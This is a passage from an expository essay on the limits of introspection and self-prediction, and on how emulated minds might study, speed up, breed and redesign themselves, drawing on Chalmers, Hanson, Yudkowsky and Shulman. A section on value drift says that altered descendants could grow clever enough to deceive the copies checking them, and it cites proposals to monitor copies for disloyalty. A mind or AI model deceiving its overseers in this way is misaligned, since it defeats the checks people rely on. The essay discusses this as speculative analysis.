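Psychologists have tested introspection by influencing people's behaviour and then asking them to explain it. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution to find was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Maier then asked how they had thought of it. Most gave answers such as "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some people had first seen a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier knew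 to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects many results of this kind. In one study, people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that they believed would make their hearts pound and hands tremble. They accepted four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed their symptoms on the pill. But only 3 of the 12 said they had thought anything like that. A typical explanation was that the person had built radios as a teenager and might have got used to shocks.

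People can also be wrong about what they used to think. In a 1973 study, high-school students discussed in groups whether to bus pupils to achieve racial integration. One member of each group secretly worked for the experimenters and argued against the others' view. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions, warning that they would check these against the original answers. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing from the start.

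Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They suggested that people explain their own behaviour using general beliefs about cause and effect, much as they would explain a stranger's. This would also account for correct reports, since people should be right whenever the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

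Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report. A reanalysis of one of Nisbett's related experiments found that participants did have some access to their mental processes. Other psychologists defended verbal reports as a rich source of data when combined with other evidence. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) discusses Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, in which people chose among identical stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right without realising that position mattered. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the decision process itself. Someone might accurately describe comparing the stockings by feel without knowing that position had influenced the choice. The distinction seems right, and it means introspection can still help reveal what a person was thinking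 about. But an emulated mind that wanted to find out how it works would also need to know the causes of its decisions.

An emulated mind could find many of the causes of its own behavior by experiment. Maier could show that the swinging cord helped people in general, but not that it helped any particular person, who might have been about to find the answer anyway. An emulated mind could start 200 copies of itself from a snapshot saved just before the hint, add slightly different background noise to each so that they didn't all behave identically, and let half of them see the cord swing. If most of that half solved the problem within a minute and hardly any of the others did, the hint caused the difference, whatever the mind remembered.

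Old snapshots could correct false memories too. A mind that believed it had always opposed busing could start a copy from before the discussion and ask that copy's opinion. After a few hundred checks like these, it would know roughly which of its reports to trust. It would still need to run experiments, because a mind that only searched a recording for a likely cause could, like Maier's subjects, settle on whatever sounded plausible.

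### Watching one's own brain while thinking

Suppose a gauge on the wall of the mind's simulated room shows the average firing rate of a group of neurons that become active when the mind is afraid. The neurons fire 20 times a second when the mind isn't looking at the gauge. High readings alarm it, so that

actual rate = 20 + 0.5 × reading

Suppose a mind watches a gauge that shows the firing rate of some of its own neurons. Their rate is normally 20, and watching the gauge adds half of whatever it shows. The gauge first shows 20, which raises the rate to 30. It then shows 30, and the rate rises to 35, then 37.5, and approaches 40. A reading of 40 is correct, because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40, and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. But the mind has only learned how active these neurons are while it watches the gauge, and they are half as active the rest of the time. If the multiplier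 were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the rate would go to 50, 95 and 162.5, and keep climbing until the neurons could fire no faster.

The gauge's reading would also always be slightly out of date, because a program has to calculate it and the mind has to notice it. People take about a fifth of a second to react to a light, and in that time a human brain produces some 17 billion spikes. Running faster doesn't help, just as it doesn't help with reading a recording. Pausing doesn't help either, because a paused mind can't read the gauge.

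An emulated mind could not keep up with a display of its own complete state. Looking at the display would change the activity of the mind's visual neurons. The display would have to show those changes, and seeing them would cause others, so every update would be out of date by the time the mind had taken it in. The mind also could not store all the information. Memorising its synaptic strengths would use up every synapse, even if each could hold a whole 4-byte number, and would change the strengths being memorised.

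Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. As *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) puts the theorem, if two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer can't tell them apart. For example, a system might consist of three switches, one of which is the observer's memory. The whole system has eight possible states but the memory has only two, so each state of the memory has to stand for several states of the system. Breuer's proof covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance plays a part in how they change.

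Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a different argument to show something similar, that every observer has some definite yes-or-no properties it can't observe perfectly. An observation leaves the observer in a state that indicates "yes" or "no", and that state is itself one of the observer's properties. One can therefore construct a property that conflicts with the observer's own answer about it. The property "this observation will end in 'no'" illustrates this, because it is absent if the observer indicates "yes" and present if it indicates "no".

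Both theorems concern perfect knowledge of a present state. They don't prevent a mind from noticing that it is more frightened than it was yesterday, or from using a rough gauge that it checks only occasionally. They also don't prevent a computer from storing the mind's complete state at noon yesterday, because the storage is outside the mind and the state no longer changes.

### Predicting one's own next choice

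A mind that predicts its own behaviour has a further problem, because it may act on the prediction. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, presents proofs that make two older arguments more precise. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even a perfectly mechanical calculator couldn't predict all its own future states. It would need complete and current information about itself, and taking in that information would change it. In 1960 the brain scientist Donald MacKay made a related argument about choices. Suppose a scientist knows someone's brain well enough to predict what the person will choose. The prediction may be right if it stays secret, but if the person hears and believes it, their brain is no longer in the state that the scientist started from. The scientist could allow for the person's belief when making the prediction, but then it might fail if the person didn't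 believe it. So MacKay thought that the person would never be unconditionally obliged to believe a prediction of their choice.

How much this matters depends on how the emulated mind reacts. Suppose it will choose tea or coffee at noon and hears a prediction of its choice just beforehand. It must react in one of four ways.

| Choice after hearing "tea" | Choice after hearing "coffee" | Predictions that come true |
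|---|---|---|
| tea | tea | "tea" |
| coffee | coffee | "coffee" |
| tea | coffee | either |
| coffee | tea | neither |

Only the contrary mind in the last row makes every prediction it hears false. In the other cases, someone who knows how the mind reacts can find a prediction that stays true after the mind hears it, just as the gauge settled at 40. An earlier claim held that a prediction can never account for how its subject will react to hearing it. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) rejects this, since the mathematics of control engineering already accounts for such reactions.

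Lloyd proved that there is no general shortcut to predicting decisions, even for minds that don't try to be contrary. Suppose a program P could take a description of any decision-maker and correctly report its yes-or-no decision within T steps. A second program, C, could then run P on whatever description it receives and give the opposite answer. If C receives its own description, it does the opposite of what P predicts, so P is wrong about C. Any method that is always right must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision itself. Lloyd concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". A similar argument, based on one of Turing's, shows that no program can predict every decision, even with unlimited time.

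The time-limited theorem is stated in computing steps, not seconds. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than real time and gives them their carefully considered decision before they have reached it. The theorem also applies only to methods that must work for every decision-maker, and many individual choices are easy to predict. Lloyd used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but always ordered the same chile rellenos, and Lloyd's wife knew what the order would be.

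Wolpert's theorems apply to devices that observe or remember as well as those that predict. Wolpert describes each device by how someone sets it up and the yes-or-no conclusion it reaches. Every such device has some question it can't reliably answer, such as whether its own conclusion will be "no", since either conclusion would be wrong. More time or a more powerful computer wouldn't help, and neither would putting the correct answer into its program beforehand.

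These limits would rarely get in the way of an emulated mind's research. As Wolpert points out, people usually want answers to particular questions, not a device that can answer all of them. For example, whether the mind's fear of dogs began with a childhood bite doesn't depend on what it concludes today. But if the mind tried to forecast its next thought exactly, that thought might well depend on the forecast.

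### Programs that contain their own description

These results may suggest that nothing can contain a complete description of itself, since the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on. But a program can do it. The trick also works in English:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

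Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole line again, including the quotation. The line has two parts, an instruction and a quoted description of it. The quotation doesn't have to describe itself, because the person following the instruction copies it. Programmers have written programs that print their own complete text in the same way. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that John von Neumann used a similar division in the late 1940s to show how a machine could reproduce itself. The machine builds whatever a tape describes and also copies the tape.

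The general result is Kleene's second recursion theorem, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. If F is any computable procedure that takes the text of a program p and some input x, then there is a program e for which

e(x) = F(e, x)

For any task that a computer can perform on a program's text, some program performs that task on its own text. For example, some program counts its own letters, and another simulates its own first thousand steps. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct a program that runs its own source code inside a simulated computer. They argue that a system may need this ability to keep improving itself without outside help. They also argue that current language models show only "quasi-introspection", partly because they have incomplete access to their own structure.

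Wolpert (2024) applies the theorem to whole universes in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*. If a universe can run any computer program, and a program can reproduce everything that happens in that universe, then the universe can contain a computer that simulates the whole universe. The simulation includes a simulated computer running the same simulation, and so on. Wolpert distinguishes this from making a clone, which begins to diverge from the original once it exists.

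Kleene's theorem is consistent with Lloyd's and Breuer's. It shows that a program can obtain its own text, which stays the same while the program runs, but having the text doesn't spare it the work of simulating itself. A program that tries to find its own final answer by simulating itself to the end never finishes, because the simulated program has to do the same thing first.

A snapshot and the simulator's program would together give an emulated mind a complete description of itself at a given moment. The mind could run this description without understanding any of it, just as a self-printing program can reproduce its own text without containing an explanation of it.

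### Studying a copy that has not heard the prediction

A mind that will choose tea or coffee at noon could try to predict its choice by running a copy of itself. At 11:50 it saves a snapshot and starts a copy that runs twice as fast. The copy reaches its own noon at 11:55 and chooses coffee, so the mind has its prediction five minutes early.

But if the copy is in exactly the same position as the mind, it also wants to know what it will choose, so it starts a copy of its own, which starts another. Each copy has to run twice as fast as the one before, so the tenth would run about a thousand times faster than the mind. Eventually some copy has to choose without hearing a prediction. If the first copy does this and chooses coffee, it shows what the mind would do without a prediction, but the mind has now heard one. The mind will probably still choose coffee if it doesn't care about predictions,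 but will choose tea if it is contrary.

The mind could find out which type it is by starting two more copies at 11:50, giving one the prediction "tea" and the other "coffee", and seeing what they choose. This would normally identify a prediction that would stay true after the mind heard it. The test wouldn't be completely certain, because the mind would have just watched two copies being tested and neither copy would have.

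Predicting a copy's choice is much easier if the copy isn't told the prediction, because then it can't deliberately do the opposite. The mind could write down "coffee", start a copy from the 11:50 snapshot, and watch it choose. On digital hardware that can replay a run exactly, the mind could be certain of the choice if another copy had already made it from the same snapshot with the same inputs, but it would only be repeating an earlier result. It would learn more by first forming a theory, such as that it chooses coffee whenever it has slept badly. It could then vary how well a hundred copies had slept, write down a prediction for each, and count how many were right. Lloyd's theorem means that no theory can be both quicker than running the copy and right every time, but a theory can be useful without being both.

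A copy can take part in such an experiment only as a subject. Wolpert's 2007 paper proves that two devices can't reliably predict each other if each can be set up independently of the other. For example, if the mind always tries to make the same choice as its copy, while the copy always tries to make a different one, at least one of them must fail. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) shows that adding a second predictor for the questions the first can't answer, and an overseer to choose between them, doesn't remove the limit, because the predictors and the overseer form one larger device with unanswerable questions of its own. So an emulated mind and its copies couldn't perfectly know their own combined present state, however many copies there were. They could still study any saved snapshot together, because thinking about it wouldn't change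 it.

A snapshot goes out of date, and how quickly this matters depends on what the mind wants to know. A record of what it was thinking ten minutes ago is a poor guide to what it is thinking now, but a fear it has had for thirty years will probably be the same next week. The rules by which its synapses learn won't change unless someone edits them. A study of the mind's design could therefore take centuries of subjective time without the answers going out of date, as long as the researchers kept using the old snapshot.

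Keeping the snapshot also helps when the results of a study change the mind that reads them. A mind that discovered why it feared dogs might become less afraid, and later experiments on its current self would no longer show the original fear. It could instead study a new copy started from the old snapshot. That copy would still be afraid and wouldn't know the explanation.

### Could a mind be too simple to understand itself?

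The physicist Emerson Pugh is usually credited with saying that if the human brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. If this is true, running an emulated mind faster would not help it understand itself, because it would have more time to think but no more capacity.

The saying is plausible if understanding a brain means holding all its details in mind at once, since storing the synaptic strengths alone would take up every synapse. But people understand many things without knowing every detail. An engineer can explain how a processor adds two numbers without knowing where each transistor is, because the same few circuits are repeated many times. An emulated mind could likewise learn how synapses store memories without memorising 10^14 synaptic strengths. How much of a brain can be explained this compactly is an open question, as it is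 for artificial networks.

Written notes also extend what a limited mind can do. A small machine with enough external memory can simulate a far more complicated one by repeatedly reading a little, doing one simple operation and writing down the result. Lloyd notes that an ordinary computer can simulate any other as long as somebody adds memory when it runs out. People similarly use paper to work through proofs that are too long to remember. An emulated mind with a large library of notes could follow an explanation of its brain that no one could hold in their head. It could follow every step, though, and still not see how the parts fit together.

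A hundred copies of the mind could also divide the work, with one group studying memory, another vision and another fear. Teams build and repair airliners this way, even though no single engineer knows how to make every part. Together the copies might be able to predict the effects of most changes to their shared design, though each would depend on its colleagues for most of the explanation. They would become harder to describe as they learned, because each would store different specialist knowledge in its synapses. But the design wouldn't grow more complicated, because the rules by which they all learned would stay the same.

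In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people are "cognitively closed" to whatever explains how brains produce consciousness, meaning that their ways of forming concepts could never lead them to understand it. In the same way, a monkey will presumably never understand what an electron is, however long it thinks. Introspection shows people only their experiences, and observing the brain shows only its physical parts. McGinn thought that neither could reveal how the two are connected. An emulated mind could observe its brain much better, but its observations would be of the same physical kind, so McGinn's argument would apply to it as well.

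Notes and colleagues help with explanations that are too long, but not with concepts that a mind can't form, so they don't answer this worry. Copies would all lack the same concept. But McGinn's argument is about consciousness, and it gives no particular reason to think that people are unable to understand explanations of memory, fear or planning. Researchers have made progress on these with ordinary concepts such as synapses, signals and learning rules. A fast mind could therefore improve its memory without ever discovering why it has experiences.

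Even after a thousand subjective years without success, the mind would find it hard to tell whether it was closed to an explanation or just hadn't found it yet. If it was closed, the missing concept would have to come from a different kind of mind, perhaps a copy whose brain it had altered (see *From studying the design to changing it*).

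## From studying the design to changing it

An emulated mind could study a snapshot of itself for centuries of subjective time and learn a great deal without thinking any better than before. To think better, it or someone else would have to change its design.

### A method that stops at human level

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the clearest reason to doubt that emulation leads beyond human ability, which is that it may not be an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) examines the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. This can't begin until people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers expects that to happen soon after they build one of human intelligence, provided that they use an extendible method.

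Machine learning is probably extendible, because a better learning algorithm or more training should produce a better system. Biological reproduction reliably produces human intelligence, but Chalmers notes that better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation is limited in the same way. Adding missing details improves an emulation of a physicist until it thinks as well as the physicist did, but further accuracy doesn't make it more intelligent.

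Chalmers still thinks emulation could help, because emulated brains could run on faster hardware or in large groups, engineers could modify them, and experiments on them could show how thinking works. But he says emulation won't get past human level without some other path to supplement it. A mind studying itself would have to get that supplement from its speed and from what it learned about itself.

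An emulated mind might not need to understand all of its own workings to improve them. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that nobody could design a mind more intelligent than a human without complete self-knowledge. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that engineers could copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory later, when they could easily experiment on the copy. This answer is sound but incomplete, because full access to a system has often failed to produce a theory of it (see *Why a complete record is not yet an explanation*). Chalmers adds that the method only has to be extendible enough to produce a mind a little above human level, because that mind might find better methods of its own.

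An explosion needs more than one such step. Chalmers calls the crucial assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that if one mind is more intelligent than another, it can design minds that are more intelligent in the same proportion. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designers. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible but admits he has no conclusive argument for it.

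### The speed explosion

Another argument needs no gain in intelligence at all. Yudkowsky's 1996 version, which Chalmers quotes, begins with the premise "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Suppose that emulated chip designers start at normal human speed. After two years they finish a computer that is twice as fast, and they move onto it. Their next two subjective years take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The total is

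2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After ten doublings the designers run at S = 1,024, with 34 hours of the four years left. After twenty, they run at just over a million times normal speed, with two minutes left. In principle, their speed becomes infinite at the end of the four years.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already reached a similar result by counting researchers instead of speeding them up. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with today's size as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

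dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first equation means that the same money buys more new researchers as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes the community grow faster than any exponential and become infinite on a definite date. This takes under five years if R = 1, which is enough spending to match the human community in a year at the starting prices. It takes about 11 years at a tenth of that spending and about 21 at a hundredth.

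Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations no longer hold, and that his own equations depended on computing costs continuing to fall, which they had done until then only because engineers kept inventing new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold before the equations failed.

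On a mailing list in November 1996, Hanson objected that computer power isn't the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why it should double every two subjective years. Another participant replied that intelligence didn't have to increase, because speed would be enough once computers matched people. Eugene Leitl doubted the trend itself, because computers were hardly getting faster at reading memory. This is a particular problem for emulations, which have to fetch a great many synapses from memory.

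Hanson's second objection exposes the weakest assumption. Designers spend part of the two years waiting for a factory to make test chips, for machines to measure them, and for builders to finish the next factory, and none of these gets faster when the designers do. The table assumes that a fixed share of the original two years is waiting.

| | No waiting | 10% waiting | 25% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
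| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second doubling | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.25 years |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 8 months | 10.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.4 days | 74 days | 6 months |
| First ten doublings together | 4 years | 5.6 years | 8 years |
| First twenty doublings together | 4 years | 7.6 years | 13 years |

With any waiting, the intervals no longer shrink toward zero, so the speed doesn't become infinite in a finite time. Progress would still be fast, since a doubling every six months is a fourfold speedup each year. But the table probably overstates the designers' progress, because it assumes that the waiting time stays the same, and each new generation of chips might need a more complicated factory.

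It also assumes that doubling a computer's speed doubles the speed of the emulated mind. Seven doublings from real time would bring the mind to S = 128, but the limit for a machine like LineShine is 93 if every simulated step waits for one message to cross its network. Later doublings would depend more on shortening the distances messages travel than on better processors.

By 1998 Yudkowsky no longer defended the scenario as a forecast. He said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever. He expected real progress to be faster, because the scenario ignored new kinds of hardware and gains in intelligence. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much development of the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had only ten-year-old computers. He thought it would be "way off base" to expect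 progress to fall back to the rate of ten years earlier, which suggests that chip designers depend on more than computers.

Software can be improved without the factories. The researcher Carl Shulman's 2008 post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* quotes Hanson's prediction that an emulation team would try many shortcuts in its program, checking each time that the emulated person stayed sane. Hanson expected gains of several orders of magnitude to come easily at first, with further gains quickly becoming hard to find. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would cut the estimated cost of an emulated mind from $8,000 per subjective hour to $8. That would change what people could afford to do with emulations, but each emulation would still think as the scanned person did.

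### Changing the design on purpose

Suppose an emulated mind finds learning harder after a subjective century. It studies its snapshots and sees that many synapses have reached their maximum strength. It predicts that raising the maximum will make learning easier, makes the change in a copy, and teaches the copy a new language. If the copy learns faster, that supports the theory. Otherwise, the mind has learned that something else was wrong and can use that to choose its next change.

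The same change could go badly wrong. Stronger synapses might make groups of neurons excite one another without limit, as in an epileptic seizure, because the rest of the brain had adapted to the old maximum. Hanson gives a general reason to expect such trouble, which is that evolution mostly left the brain's old systems alone and added new functions by wrapping modules around them. He therefore expected early uploads to be ordinary human minds with add-ons around them. In his view, the upload era would end when people understood the brain's high-level organisation well enough to change it substantially, for example by merging two copies into one mind. Moravec expects this kind of redesign near the beginning of the era.

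Emulated minds could also become more productive without any redesign. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests regularly saving snapshots of an emulated worker and picking the one taken when it was most alert. For each short task, the operators would start a copy from that snapshot, let it do the task and delete it, so no copy would be tired or bored. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour, but it is a one-time gain.

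Shulman expects more from education. Operators could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and use the best as the starting point for the next round. The copies could keep improving for some time, but they might stop because brains have a limited capacity to learn. In his reply, Chalmers recalls a teacher in one of his audiences who pointed out that the argument for an intelligence explosion would also predict a "teaching explosion", in which great teachers train greater ones. Chalmers doubted it, partly because of this limit, which an emulation shares until someone changes it.

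### Breeding better copies

A mind that can't predict which changes would help could try random ones and observe the results. Sotala describes altering many copies and keeping the best, and one proposal is to turn this method into an evolutionary algorithm. Operators would test each round of copies for something like general intelligence and use the best as parents of the next round.

The number of possible changes depends on what the operators vary. Altering one synapse out of 10^14 would probably do nothing noticeable, so they would vary the rules that many synapses or neurons share. Suppose there are 1,000 such rules, in line with Byrnes's guess about the number of working parts in the brain's design. Adjusting one rule at a time, slightly up or down, gives 2,000 variants.

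Testing the variants is expensive because nobody knows a quick test for the ability to do original research. If each variant needs six subjective months, one round takes 1,000 subjective years and costs about $70 billion at $8,000 per subjective hour. If all the variants ran at once at S = 5, they could finish in five weeks, but they would need 40 million H100s, close to the world's forecast stock for the end of 2026. Trying every pair of changes would take about two million variants and a million subjective years, which a thousand copies running at S = 1,000 could complete in one calendar year.

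Most changes to a working brain do harm, which makes the testing cheaper but ethically worse. If 1,900 of the 2,000 variants showed obvious faults on the first subjective day, the operators could stop them then and give six months only to the other 100. The round would take about 55 subjective years instead of 1,000 and cost about $4 billion. But stopping early saves money only on faults that show up quickly, and a variant that became paranoid in its third year would pass even the six-month test.

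Small improvements would be hard to detect. Suppose a change makes a mind 1 per cent more productive, while the output of unaltered copies varies by about 20 per cent from one run to the next. The operators would need about 3,200 runs with the change and 3,200 without it to be reasonably confident of the difference. Starting the altered and unaltered copies from the same snapshot and giving them the same tasks would reduce the variation due to mood, fatigue and luck. If the remaining variation were 2 per cent, 32 runs of each would be enough.

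The operators would also be breeding for whatever their tests measured. Chalmers warns that an ability that improves itself might not improve other abilities. Breeding for programming skill might produce excellent programmers who were no better at forming new concepts, and the mind might need a new concept to understand itself.

The operators also could not easily combine the results of separate lines of copies. Hanson's 2010s work on emulated workers assumes that copies would specialise, and in *Shulman On Superorgs* he notes that there may be no easy way to merge their adaptations into a single mind. The operators could put two altered learning rules into the same copy, though the rules might interfere with each other. But if one copy had learned chemistry and another law, each would have stored its knowledge in its own pattern of synapses, and nobody would know how to combine the patterns.

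Chalmers distinguishes between climbing a hill, where each small step has to improve on the last, and leaping to a better hill some distance away. Breeding can only climb, so it would miss a redesign that needed ten changes at once if the first nine did harm by themselves. Chalmers thinks such dead ends are less likely than they sound because a mind can vary in so many ways. Someone who understood the design could make all ten changes together, so even partial understanding would be valuable. Breeders could also use it to decide which rules to leave alone.

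### The copies that go wrong

A hundred rounds of this breeding scheme would produce 190,000 visibly damaged minds. If each lived for one subjective day, they would live a total of 520 subjective years, and some of those days could be terrible. Shulman expects most such experiments would leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, and says deleting the failures would be essential to make room for new ones.

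Shulman's answer is to use people who accept deletion. An emulated mind might regard itself and its copies as one person, and so see the deletion of a copy as the loss of only that copy's recent memories. Hanson compares this to forgetting a party after drinking too much. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

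Hanson thinks ordinary contracts would be enough. Emulated minds could agree to the terms of a copy's life, including when it would end, before anyone created the copy. But that works less well when the experimenter alters the copy, which is then bound by terms that only the unaltered mind accepted. If the change makes the copy terrified of death, it will want to break an agreement that its predecessor made calmly. The predecessor can't know beforehand what the copy will want, because finding that out is part of the experiment. A badly damaged copy might not even understand the agreement.

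In his work on the ethics of emulations, Sandberg recommends assuming that an emulation could have any mental property the original brain had, and treating it accordingly. He notes that operators could relieve an emulation's pain by blocking the simulated pain signals, without the side effects of drugs. Blocking them would do less for a copy whose damage caused confusion or dread.

Operators could pause a damaged copy and save it in the hope that someone could repair it later. Saving all 190,000 at 0.4 petabytes each would take 76 exabytes, about 330 times the storage of the Aurora supercomputer. On digital hardware, they could instead save only the change they made and a record of the copy's inputs, then recreate the copy by exact replay from the original snapshot. But the replay would make the copy go through the same bad experiences again.

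These problems favour less cautious researchers. The first people to undergo a risky scan would probably be unusually tolerant of risk, and the emulations willing to breed altered copies of themselves would be those who didn't mind creating damaged ones. According to the proposal for breeding uploads, a regulator or a single owner of the technology could choose more careful candidates, although it would then matter a great deal who that owner was.

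### When a copy wants something else

A change can leave a mind healthy and clever but alter what it cares about. Futurists call this value drift. An unaltered emulation starts with the values of the person whose brain was scanned, and people know the faults of human values well. Chalmers considers starting with those values an advantage of emulation over other routes to machine intelligence, but he expects copies' values to differ more if designers tweak the copies.

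Breeding makes drift in values likely because the test selects for ability and does not constrain values. Drift could also go unnoticed if each generation judged the next. If each generation kept 95 per cent of the previous one's values, neighbouring generations would seem much alike, but only about 36 per cent of the original values would remain after twenty generations. A better check would be to start a copy from the original snapshot each time and ask it to judge the newest generation. That might work until the descendants became too clever for the copy to follow, or clever enough to deceive it.

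Shulman suggests testing copies psychologically, putting them in staged situations and watching their simulated brains for signs of disloyalty. Copies might also agree to be deleted before they had time to change. Hanson replies that long genetic and cultural evolution has already suited human minds to loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction might make them less mentally agile. He also thinks working from a single trusted template would greatly reduce innovation, since copies that adapt to different jobs come up with different ideas.

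Slower breeding might reduce the drift, because each improved generation would have longer to study the method and might find ways to raise intelligence while changing values less. Operators could also stop after a few rounds and have the slightly cleverer minds work on designing a safe successor from scratch. Both plans require everyone who can alter emulations to be equally patient. Shulman expects the opposite if emulations compete for work. He thinks a change that raised both output and the risk of insanity could spread because those who refused it would go out of business. He also cites Bostrom, who warned in 2004 that unrestrained competition among emulations could leave a future without happiness, humour or conscious experience.

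Someone might also change an upload's values deliberately. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that crude methods such as drugs, or even torture, would become more effective if people could retry them from the same starting point until something worked. He did not advocate this, but thought somebody would probably do it if it were effective. He hoped it would be unnecessary, because people's values already vary so much that employers could choose uploads who wanted to work.

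### Many small insights or a loop that feeds itself

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 argument between the two about whether a small team could improve its own tools so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had shown the public its first computer mouse, along with working hypertext and video conferencing. The tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

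Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak. In his view, the strength of such a loop depends on how quickly and directly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better text editor improves an engineer's tools but leaves the engineer's brain unchanged. Yudkowsky thought that brains able to improve brains produce stronger feedback, and that this helped explain why humans came to dominate the world while Engelbart did not.

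Emulations fall between the two cases. Emulated programmers who write a faster emulation program speed themselves up as soon as they install it, a much tighter loop than Engelbart's. According to a later summary of Shulman's 2008 post, a project could start an intelligence explosion once it had emulated its own engineers and could run them faster than people. But the loop would mainly make them faster, and if Hanson is right about software, those gains would soon get harder to find. Yudkowsky's case for explosive growth relies mostly on programs designed for self-improvement, not on human brains, so he and Hanson disagree less about emulations than about artificial intelligence in general.

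Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a simple way to compare their positions. He uses "recalcitrance" for how hard a system is to improve, and writes

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ recalcitrance

Yudkowsky emphasises that the effort going into improvement grows as the mind improves, while Hanson emphasises that further improvement gets harder as the easy gains run out. Running an emulated mind faster increases the effort, at least until the mind spends most of its time waiting. The extra speed does not make the brain easier to redesign, but successful self-study would.

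If every 1 per cent gain in ability took 10 per cent more thinking than the one before, a mind that sped up a thousandfold could make about 72 more gains before each new one took as long, in calendar time, as gains had taken just before the speedup. Together they would roughly double its ability. If every gain instead took the same amount of thinking, its ability would grow exponentially while that held, and a thousandfold speedup would make it grow a thousand times faster. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for a human brain, because nobody has yet improved one by redesigning it.

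Speed and numbers might matter more than intelligence. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be far beyond humans even if its thinking were no better than theirs. Emulations could not do this in one second, because it would require a speed factor of about 158 million. At S = 1,000, a few hundred good emulated physicists could do five years of thinking in less than two days, but they would still have to wait for the reactors to be built.
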